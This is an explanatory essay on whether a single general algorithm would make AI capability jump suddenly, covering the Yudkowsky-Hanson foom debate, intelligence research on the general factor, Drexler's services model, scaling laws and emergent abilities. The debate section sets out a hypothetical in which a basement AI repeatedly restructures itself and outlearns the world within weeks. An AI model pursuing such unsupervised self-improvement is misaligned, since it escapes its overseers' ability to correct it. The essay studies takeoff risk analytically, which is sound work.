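# Does a unified cognitive architecture imply sudden jumps in capability?

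## The argument from one general algorithm to a sudden jump

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers who study AI risk disagree about how long it will last. A slow takeoff takes years or decades, with many weaker systems coming first, while a fast one takes months, weeks or even hours. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, explains why the difference matters. In a slow takeoff, developers have time to test systems slightly below human level, governments have time to prepare, and many companies and states shape the result. A fast takeoff gives little warning, so the methods for keeping AI safe have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever owns the first such system may control what happens next.

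One argument for a fast takeoff starts from the architecture of the mind. General intelligence may have a unified architecture, in which a single algorithm does most of the thinking whether the task is physics, cookery or chess, or it may be a bundle of separate mechanisms that each handle one kind of task. According to this argument, if there is a single algorithm, somebody will one day find it and AI capability will jump that day, whereas if there is only a bundle, people will have to build the mechanisms one at a time and progress will be gradual. The argument depends on several assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

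### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then called the Singularity Institute), and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the question on a shared blog from June to December 2008. They debated it again live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and the transcript. "Foom" is a comic-book noise, used here to mean an explosion of ability. Yudkowsky expected this explosion to take weeks or hours and to produce a system that could quickly develop technology that would take humans decades, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of both men's predictions.

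Yudkowsky pictured a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds some deep insights, combines them with other researchers' published work, and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson pictured something more like the farming and industrial revolutions, with many contributions from across the economy and no single inventor far ahead of the rest.

At Jane Street the two men traced their disagreement to the relative importance of architecture and content. Yudkowsky thought a mind mostly needed the right architecture. He argued that the brain's design cannot be all that complicated, because it has to fit into a genome with only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body. But he did not think a single trick would be enough. After comparing what cognitive science already explained with what it didn't, he guessed that about ten more insights were missing, each as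 big as Judea Pearl's account of cause and effect. So even for its best-known advocate, "one algorithm" is shorthand for a compact design that a few people could understand in full.

Hanson thought a mind was mostly content, meaning millions of routines, facts and strategies. He compared it to New York. Someone could lay out a new city in the desert with better streets and pipes, but hardly anyone would move there, because a city's value lies in its people and the many specific things they do. He framed the choice between the two views as whether laptops would gain everything in a human head at once, after passing some threshold, or slowly acquire the various kinds of algorithm that heads contain.

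The most useful statement of the dispute came a few days later. For Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics. He then spelled out the scenario that large insights would make possible:

- AI research reaches some pivotal level, and one team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it.
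- That AI looks for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams together, finds one, and restructures itself to use it.
- After several rounds (or only one, if the insight is big enough) it is so good at thinking in general that it learns more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows.

Silicon is faster than neurons, and people can copy and edit software, but Hanson did not count these advantages as architectural insights that could cause a sudden jump, because every competing team has them.

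Yudkowsky had offered six reasons to think that big insights remained to be found. They included the common factor in human IQ scores, humans' success compared with chimpanzees, the many systematic errors in human reasoning, and the invention of science, which sped up progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied to each. He argued that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources, so the errors need not point to a bad design. He also argued that science required no change to brains, but had to wait for a large enough community of people in touch with one another. His own case rested mainly on the record of innovation, where most of the value comes from many small improvements and widely useful ones are rarer. He thought this applied to intelligence because it has about the widest scope there is. He added that older AI researchers tend to see new architectures as rearrangements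 of old ones, and cited Doug Lenat, who had concluded from building Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky admired, that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge.

Hanson's key issue combines two properties of an insight, its generality and its size. A general insight improves thinking on every topic. The basement scenario requires an insight that is both general and large, because a discovery that made all thinking one per cent better would be general but would not produce a noticeable leap.

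The Jane Street debate was also about who would benefit. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky asked the audience to separate the question of whether a machine could make such a gain in capability at all from the question of whether one project would get there before the others. Architecture is most directly relevant to how large and abrupt the gain would be.

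### What counts as a jump

The word "sudden" is vague, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a way to measure it (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work). A discontinuity, or capability jump, occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if scores on a translation test have risen by two points a year and a new system beats the record by twenty points overnight, that is a jump of about ten years. AI Impacts gives a smaller example from a standard list of chess programs' ratings, where 2007 brought a bit over five years of progress at once.

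The measure takes some judgement, because the old trend can be extended in different ways, such as along a straight line or an exponential curve. The result also depends on which quantity one plots. AI Impacts excluded quantities that start from zero. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, but the total number of scooters of all makes barely changed. Jumps of more than ten years on measures that people naturally care about appear to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five in the history of technology, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

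A capability jump is different from a change in the rate of progress. If the translation scores start rising by ten points a year instead of two, progress has sped up, but no single system scores far above the last one. Hanson interprets the great transitions of human history this way. In his view, whatever first set humans apart raised the growth rate of the population they could support, without immediately increasing that population, and farming and industry later did the same.

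Growth can also be very fast and still continuous. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares a bond whose owner spends the interest with one whose owner reinvests it. The first yields y = mt, a straight line. The second obeys dy/dt = my, so it grows faster the more there is, and the solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt). With a large enough m, the curve reaches any height in a short time. Yet each point lies only slightly above the one before, and anyone who had fitted the curve could have predicted it. Daily measurements would show gradual growth even if yearly ones seemed to show a jump. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, uses "fast continuous takeoff" for growth whose rate itself keeps rising. AI Impacts likewise says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is not strictly a discontinuity, though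 it could look very much like one to the people living through it.

AI could in principle transform the world in a few months without a jump in capability, and a ten-year jump on some measure could change the world little.

### Five premises

The argument from one general algorithm to a sudden jump in capability requires five premises. Neither man listed them this way, but all five appear in the debate or in later writing about it.

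1. One algorithm does most of the work of general intelligence.
2. That algorithm is all-or-nothing: with a part missing, it hardly works at all.
3. Systems just short of it are of little use, so nothing already in service does nearly as well.
4. Whatever else the finished system needs, such as computers, data and knowledge, is at hand or quickly gained.
5. The outcome that people measure responds at once.

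AI Impacts reconstructs the reasoning behind premise 1 as follows. People may discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step must bring a lot of progress. Some suspect that intelligence is simple because evolution found it relatively quickly. Others think that the mental moves behind the game of Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, and Yudkowsky later offered the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpy progress, as Hanson reports in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be the algorithm. In that case, people only need to gather enough hardware to run it, and hardware is usually expected to progress steadily. So even if premise 1 is true, progress may be smooth.

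The classic image for premise 2 comes from *Hard Takeoff*, where Yudkowsky wrote of a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He drew the idea from the difference between chimpanzees and humans, but wrote that the comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold and that the human lead might instead be the sum of a cascade of improvements. He had also guessed that it was a cascade a little earlier, in Yudkowsky (2008), *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

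Premise 3 is easy to confuse with the all-or-nothing claim, and Yudkowsky's telephone example from 2011 covers both. He said that dialing nine-tenths of his phone number correctly does not get you nine-tenths of Eliezer Yudkowsky. But even if an algorithm works perfectly or not at all, older designs may already do the same job almost as well. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player. Its makers can copy it onto millions of machines overnight, but on each machine it replaces a slightly worse audio player, so capability does not jump. The size of a jump depends on how much better the new system is than the best older one, not on how far the new system was from working the day before.

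Hanson thought the weak point was premise 4, because the box in the basement starts out knowing almost nothing and has to overtake a civilisation that has been accumulating knowledge for millennia. Yudkowsky replied that it could read the internet very fast. He also thought that computing hardware had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to think with it. If so, there was an overhang, meaning spare computing power that a new method could use immediately. Without something like this, the team that finds the algorithm must spend years building computers and collecting data, and capability rises gradually.

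Premise 5 concerns the measure. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, in a world that can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the growth rate is the same. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that get a little better every year until, one year, they can reach the next island. Outcomes can also lag behind ability. For example, Yudkowsky expects regulators to hold back self-driving cars long after the cars work, in which case a leap in driving ability would be slow to reach the roads.

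Only premise 1 of the five is about architecture, so proving that general intelligence runs on one algorithm would not affect the other four. Premise 2, the all-or-nothing premise, says that ability depends on having every part in place, which could be true of a bundle of parts as well as a single algorithm. Premise 3 is about the competition, premise 4 is about supplies, and premise 5 is about the link between what a system can do and what observers record.

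The premises also do not form a simple chain. Let x be how far research has got, a(x) the ability of the best system at that point, and o(a) the outcome that ability brings about. Observers see the combination, o(a(x)), which can jump in two ways. First, a can have a step in it, which premises 2 and 3 supply. Premise 5 then has to hold only in a weak form, in which the outcome jumps without delay when ability does. Second, a can rise smoothly while o jumps at some threshold of ability. Premise 5 then holds in a strong form and produces the jump by itself, so an algorithm that improves bit by bit could still bring about a sudden change in the world. The same threshold would apply to a bundle of skills, since o depends on how much ability there is and not on what kind of system supplies it.

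### Four combinations

Hanson later drew a related distinction in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), between lumpy innovation, where progress comes in a few big pieces, and lumpy tasks, where one large system does many jobs because splitting them up would be inefficient. His case against foom had always concerned innovation. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, the report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that prompted the essay, is about tasks. Drexler expects general ability to come from a large collection of specialised services, including the service of developing new services. Hanson quotes critics who expect a single unified agent to eventually outperform such a collection. Progress could still be fast without a unified agent, since Drexler foresees AI-driven research speeding up AI research, with the improvement spread across many systems.

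Architecture and suddenness thus make two separate axes, and each of the four combinations has at least one plausible example.

| | Smooth | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | One learning algorithm, already known, that improves steadily as hardware gets cheaper | A general reasoner that barely works until its designers add the last gear |
| **Bundled** | Laptops that take on the mind's many algorithms one after another | A computer copy of a whole human brain that fails until it is almost exactly right |

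The brain copy was Hanson's own example. He thought the contents of human heads would most likely reach silicon through whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and run a detailed model of its cells. Nobody would need to understand thinking in general, because the emulation would carry over together all the millions of routines that Hanson believed make up a mind. He granted Yudkowsky that the threshold would be sharp, since an emulation is useless until it is correct, and then works as well as the person it came from. The effect would depend on the price of computing at that moment. If computers were cheap, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at high speed. If they were still expensive, which Hanson thought more likely, the team would have one slow and costly mind.

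## What a unified architecture is

Premise 1 holds that one algorithm does most of the work of general intelligence. But people who call a mind or an AI system "unified" can mean at least four different things:

1. **One learning algorithm.** A single rule for learning from experience produces all of the system's skills.
2. **One mechanism inside the trained system.** Once learning is over, the same machinery does the thinking whatever the task.
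3. **One general factor.** Across many people or many AI models, scores on different tests rise and fall together, so that a single number captures most of the differences.
4. **One product or agent.** A user can bring every kind of task to the same system.

The argument for a jump is about mechanisms, so it requires either a single learning algorithm or a single mechanism inside the trained system. A system with thousands of separate parts could still show a general factor and work as an all-purpose product, so neither proves that the system has a single algorithm or mechanism, though people often cite them as evidence.

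### One learner with many specialised parts

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is the usual biological example of a single learner. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a forum essay, defends the universal-learner view, in which the genome supplies only the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience fills in the rest. The essay contrasts this with the view of evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who see the mind as a collection of inborn programs, each evolved for one job, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. The universal-learner view goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has much the same structure throughout.

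Brain regions may get their jobs from their inputs, so those jobs aren't necessarily inborn just because the same regions do them in brain after brain. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That part developed the pattern detectors typical of visual cortex and began to process sight, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex does. Similarly, blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes process these sounds largely in visual cortex.

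These experiments are good evidence that sensory regions share a learning method, but weaker evidence about planning or language, because nobody has rerouted those. The essay's map of the brain also includes a cerebellum, a hippocampus, a reward system and a central controller, all built differently from the cortex. The cortex may well have one learning algorithm, but by adulthood it has specialised regions, so no single mechanism does all the thinking.

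The same is true of current language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers in which the representation of each word draws on those of other words. A single training rule adjusts all the connections to make the network better at predicting the next word. Yet the trained network contains many distinct circuits, groups of connections that each do a particular job, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Specialisation can emerge even among parts that start out alike. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes a translation system with thousands of small sub-networks of the same design and a component that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the sub-networks came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them those roles.

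Everything is unified at a low enough level. All the circuits in a transformer use the same arithmetic, and all the programs on a laptop run on the same processor. The level that matters for the argument about jumps is the one at which people make improvements. A mechanism counts as general at that level if improving it makes the system better at every task.

How fast capability rises also depends on which of the two kinds of mechanism is missing. A system built on a newly discovered general learning algorithm could learn physics but would start with no knowledge of it. Drexler writes that such an algorithm would "enable but not entail" any particular competence, because time, information and computing power limit what it learns. Capability would then rise as fast as the system learned, which premise 4 covers. Adding a missing mechanism to an already trained system could have a more immediate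 effect, because the system would already have the knowledge. The cortex and the transformer are both evidence for general learners, but neither is much evidence that trained systems lack a mechanism of this second kind.

### Why a general factor does not show a single mechanism

Yudkowsky expected big undiscovered insights partly because human IQ scores share a common factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden dimensions that would reproduce such correlations. The main one for mental tests, called g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

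A general factor such as g describes how individuals differ, so it doesn't show whether they think with a single mechanism. People could share one general reasoning algorithm without showing any general factor, because a mechanism that everyone has in identical form doesn't affect anyone's rank. A general factor can also appear without a shared mechanism. If someone tested a thousand laptops on video editing, games and spreadsheets, they would probably find a general factor because expensive laptops have faster chips and more memory, even though each task runs on a different program. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes the inference from a general factor to a general intelligence module in the brain as a famous example of confusing individual differences with mechanisms.

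In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson offered three other explanations of the human factor. The first is assortative mating. If people who are good at one thing have children with people who are good at another, genes for unrelated talents end up in the same families. The second is that abilities complement each other, so skill at one task helps with another. The third is some overall resource in brain chemistry, which would be like the laptop's memory. None of these requires clever people to have a piece of architecture that others lack, and Hanson saw little reason to believe they do.

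Intelligence researchers have developed related ideas in more detail, starting with the sampling theory that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, Thomson thought that each test draws on many small mental elements, or "bonds", and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. Suppose that a mind has a thousand independent, equally important bonds and that each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half of their bonds, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, even though no bond is used in every test.

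Critics of sampling theory, chiefly Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, pointed out that some very narrow tests are closely related to g, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. They also noted that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks surely use many of the same bonds. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust. They think sampling theory must be at least partly right, because it is probably impossible to write a test that measures only one thing.

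The mutualism model explains g without any overlap between tests. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, introduce it by way of lakes. Suppose that lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and more plants. An ecologist would not have to look for a hidden "lake factor", because water, fish and plants affect one another. The model applies equations from ecology to a growing mind:

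dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one mental process, such as memory or reasoning, and aᵢ is its growth rate.

- Every process starts out small. Left to itself, it would grow along an S-shaped curve until it reached its own limit, Kᵢ.
- The limits are independent of one another, so a child with a high limit for memory is no more likely than others to have a high limit for vocabulary.
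- Processes also help each other grow, and Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, which in turn make short-term memory more efficient.
- Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Each process ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen processes each, an average limit of 3, and every M set to 0.05. With these numbers, the solution to the last equation is xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2S)/1.05, where S is the sum of a person's sixteen limits. An average process reaches 12 instead of 3, so most of a person's ability comes from mutual help. Because S appears in the formula for every process, people with a high S do well at everything. The correlations came out close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. When the researchers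 set M to zero, the correlations vanished. When they made some of the links slightly negative, they got much the same result as in the original simulation.

However, S is a property of the whole brain, not a mechanism in one part of it. It may be high in one person because of exceptional memory and in another because of exceptional language.

The researchers also simulated the conventional explanation, with no mutual help but limits that rise and fall together, and the scores looked almost the same. When all the links are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same pattern of covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. We therefore can't distinguish these two models using scores from a single round of testing, however many people take part.

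Following people over time can help distinguish mutualism from g theory. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these gains better than g theory did, but the study covered only two abilities over a short period. Mutualism also has critics, including Gilles Gignac, who objected that the general factor is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. The model's defenders dispute his reasoning. Van der Maas and colleagues now suspect that mutualism, overlapping tests and a few central processes such as working memory all contribute to the general factor. The human general factor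 is therefore compatible with a single mechanism but provides little evidence for one.

### The general factor in AI models

AI models have a general factor too, and it is stronger than the human one. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores on a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The study kept the 421 that had scores on enough benchmarks, but its main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic" and imitated paid professional work or the use of software tools. The other eight covered areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions.

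Zhu put all the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that captured the most variation among the models. This first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation. To test for further dimensions, Zhu checked whether each component explained more than it would in random data of the same size, and only the first did.

Zhu had fixed the hypotheses in advance, and two of the predictions failed. Both concerned results after adjusting for the models' release dates. Newer models tend to do better on everything, and release date alone explains about half of the variation in the general factor. One prediction was that the economic benchmarks would form a factor of their own after the adjustment. The other was that, in a three-factor version of the analysis, the adjustment would lower the leading factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The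 share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so this result is weak evidence either way.

The connection with release date suggests an ordinary explanation for much of the factor. New generations of models usually have newer data, better algorithms and more refined training, which can raise coding and science scores together whether the two skills depend on one circuit or on thousands. There are also hints of more than one factor. When Zhu predicted each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors explained 81 per cent of the variation and a simple average explained 77 per cent, but the average did better with a different family of statistical methods. The number of factors also depends on the method. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60.

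The correlations suggest that a model that jumped ahead on one of these benchmarks would probably jump ahead on most of the others. But a general factor can rise smoothly or abruptly, and we can't predict which from its share of the variance.

### One product made of many services

An all-purpose product is even weaker evidence of what is inside it. A company could accept any intellectual task and pass it to one of thousands of narrow AI systems for translation, engineering design, legal research and so on. To the customer, this would be one general intelligence, even though the systems behind it might have nothing in common.

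This is roughly the future that Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover it. A dispatcher compares numerical descriptions of the task and the available services, and picks the closest match. If no tile covers a task, a development service trains a new system for it, which takes longer and costs more. If that fails too, broader and slower services do AI research from scratch. In Drexler's view, the whole arrangement is general AI, because it can acquire and use an indefinitely wide range of abilities. He expects it to stay divided for the same reasons that corporations do. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other, so learning them separately and in parallel is efficient.

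Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that tasks can be divided so neatly among separate services. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations, essays and general knowledge, while writing his critique. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He added that people use mostly the same faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging them is more efficient. Even choosing and combining services for a new task seems to require a broad understanding of the world.

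Ngo did say, however, that a general AI might be modular. He objected to making humans define the modules, or even understand them, when training can find better ones. Another critic, Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, expected services to come first but then to lose to single systems trained end to end, meaning that one training process shapes the whole system for the final task. The critics have mostly been right on this point. One language model now translates, summarises, converses and writes code, though companies still adapt such models to particular jobs and combine them with other tools.

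### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

In Hanson's terms, Drexler and his critics disagreed about lumpy tasks, not lumpy innovation. Economists ask a similar question about how much work a single firm should do. A firm tends to do in-house the work that needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and it buys the rest. Without such reasons to be big, smaller firms are usually more efficient, so Marx was wrong to expect capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Hanson suspected that AI theorists were making a similar mistake when they imagined vast systems with hardly any internal structure.

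In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained how the two kinds of lumpiness are connected. He thinks that most of the value of any toolkit, including the mind's, lies in many specific tools. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, it adds little to the whole. There would be a few big discoveries to make only if intelligence had a few big pieces. Hanson suggested that people believe in big pieces because they are thinking of academic brilliance. They look at a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann and assume that about five things in his mind must have been better, not a hundred thousand.

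Suppose a hundred equally valuable tasks each have their own AI system. A discovery that makes one system 10 per cent better raises total performance by 0.1 per cent. If a single system does all hundred tasks, the same improvement raises the total by 10 per cent. So a unified system makes progress lumpier, in the sense that each discovery has a hundred times the effect on total performance.

A unified architecture magnifies small discoveries as well as large ones. If engineers find a hundred improvements a year that each make the single system 0.1 per cent better, it improves by about 10 per cent over the year with no visible step. So the fact that one system does many jobs does not imply that its improvements come in large steps. That depends on how large the individual discoveries are, and the evidence on their size comes from the history of technology, not from the number of jobs a system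 can do.

Lumpy innovation doesn't require lumpy tasks either. If the hundred separate systems all learn by the same method, and someone finds a much better method, their owners can retrain all of them. All hundred then improve suddenly, though each still does only one job.

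## A single general ability: smooth growth and sudden results

Language models nearly satisfy premise 1, at least for learning, because one training rule produces all of their skills. Yet they improve smoothly over a very wide range of sizes. If such a system changes the world suddenly, the suddenness must come from premise 5, which concerns how a system's abilities relate to the outcomes people measure.

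### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that really did come next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When researchers train a series of models of different sizes, the loss follows a regular curve, known as a scaling law:

L − L∞ ∝ N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, since no model can predict text perfectly. α sets how steeply the loss falls as N grows. Similar laws relate loss to the amount of training data and computing power.

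In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an α of about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for study. This is close to the 0.076 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. With an exponent this small, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss only about 17 per cent lower. But the improvement is dependable. Curves of this kind extend over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a paper better known for describing abilities that don't improve so smoothly. The largest of the seven Pythia models didn't fit the curve, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of their estimate. Still, none of these curves shows loss collapsing at some particular size, as it would with Yudkowsky's last gear.

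Most people, though, care less about loss itself than about whether a model can add, write a working program or do somebody's job.

### How steady improvement brings sudden results

Suppose that a system's general ability rises by 0.1 a month, and that it passes a task as soon as its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. Suppose also that the difficulties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Then

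share of tasks passed = Φ((ability − average difficulty) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system passes 16 per cent of tasks when its ability is one standard deviation below the average difficulty, and 84 per cent when it is one standard deviation above. To get from one to the other, ability has to rise by 2σ. If σ is 2, that takes 40 months. If σ is 0.2, it takes 4.

The table follows a system that starts 2 units below the average difficulty.

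| Month | Tasks passed if σ = 2 | Tasks passed if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0% |
| 10 | 31% | 0% |
| 18 | 46% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 22 | 54% | 84% |
| 30 | 69% | 100% |
| 40 | 84% | 100% |

The system is identical in both columns and improves at the same rate. Only the spread of the tasks differs.

The right-hand column can produce a capability jump of the kind AI Impacts measures. Suppose the developer releases a new version once a year, so that ability rises by 1.2 between releases. If one version's ability is 0.6 below the average difficulty, it passes about 0.1 per cent of tasks, and the next version passes 99.9 per cent. The score had risen by only about 0.1 percentage points the year before, so on a straight-line trend the new version represents more than 700 years of progress, even though ability rose by the usual 1.2. Monthly tests would have shown a steep but continuous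 rise in the score.

A unified architecture makes this kind of suddenness more likely than a bundle of separate mechanisms does, because a system that uses one ability for every task will master all tasks of similar difficulty at about the same time. A bundle would do so only if many separate projects happened to succeed at once. Tasks that need several different skills follow another pattern, which is explained in the next section.

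Rohin Shah argued along these lines in the Alignment Newsletter, commenting on Hanson's view that intelligence is a large set of tools. Shah thinks that just a few underlying factors, such as the ability to process culture, let humans learn so many tasks so quickly, and that almost every task requires nearly human levels of them. He therefore expects the number of tasks at which AI beats people to rise "suddenly" once AI gets close to those levels. He still thinks AI itself is much more likely to have a gradual takeoff than a discontinuous one. He also dislikes measuring progress by the number of tasks won, because it would hardly change until AI was nearly at human level. In the right-hand column of the table, that number stays at zero for well over a year while ability climbs steadily.

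Psychologists have debated a similar problem in children, whose word learning speeds up sharply in their second year. Many proposed that the child changes in some way, such as by realizing that things have names. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, showed that a learner whose way of learning never changes can produce the same speedup. He simulated 10,000 words that took different amounts of time to learn, with few easy words and many moderately hard ones. Every word gained one point at each time step, and the simulated child knew a word once that word had enough points. The child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and 3,966 in the next 600, which is nearly twelve times as fast. Learning still accelerated when each new word made the remaining ones slightly harder to learn.

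However, the result depends on the assumed difficulties. Mayor and Plunkett (2010), in *Vocabulary Spurt*, pointed out that word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. If a child has to hear every word the same number of times to learn it, the hundredth word takes a hundred times as long as the first and the thousandth takes a thousand times as long, so vocabulary grows at a constant rate. They also ran the simulation on 2.6 million words of real parental speech and found no spurt. They objected that McMurray's frequency-based simulations had used the logarithms of word frequencies, which changes the distribution. They believed that children do become better learners in their second year, but allowed that further differences in difficulty between words could also produce a spurt.

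Both sides accept the mathematical points that a spurt in results doesn't show that the learner has changed, and that a constant learner produces a spurt only if many tasks are close together in difficulty. Whether the tasks that matter for AI are this close together is an empirical question, and the abilities that appeared as language models grew provide some evidence.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

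Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. Current models passed all these thresholds long ago.

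In one of the examples, a larger model overcame a failure that had seemed to come from the architecture. The Word in Context test asks a model to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that a model that reads text in both directions might do better. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic one-directional design as GPT-3. The version with 62 billion parameters did not beat chance, but the version with 540 billion clearly did.

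Each ability that Wei and colleagues list appeared suddenly, but the thresholds were far apart, as in the left-hand column of the table. Writing out the working began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, while Word in Context required about 2.5 × 10²⁴, or some 28,000 times as many. The list mixes different models and training methods and includes only abilities that people noticed, so it can't show how closely the thresholds for the harder tasks in human jobs cluster.

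Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that emergent abilities appear because of the researcher's choice of measure, and that the same model outputs can show sudden or gradual improvement depending on how they are scored.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which have to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, success on the whole task rises from 0.5 per cent to 60 per cent, but someone who scored single steps would report a gain of nine percentage points. On a task with 5 steps, the same improvement raises success from 59 to 95 per cent, which would be less surprising.

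Addition works this way, because an answer with one wrong digit scores zero. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that when Schaeffer and his co-authors gave credit for each correct digit, larger models got steadily more of the sequence right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the argument to a hidden score that grows smoothly with scale s, as z = a log s + b, and a test that records a pass only when z exceeds a threshold τ. In this setup, which is the difficulty model with just one task, the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single scale.

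Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They found that on six of their emergent tasks, the models' loss was already improving at sizes where the ordinary score was still near chance. They thought the scoring method did not fully explain emergence, partly because abilities also emerged on tasks that don't require a long answer, such as multiple-choice questions.

"Mirage" is the right word for an apparent jump in a model's underlying ability. But an employer who needs fifty steps done without a mistake has good reason to use the strict measure. To that employer, the model at 0.90 was useless and the model at 0.99 might be worth paying for. This is the strong form of premise 5, in which a smooth rise in ability produces a sudden change in outcome. Schaeffer's argument therefore removes one reason to believe in sudden leaps of ability, but it also implies that outcomes can change suddenly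 without them. The change is more gradual if people can check and correct each step, because the probabilities no longer multiply in this way.

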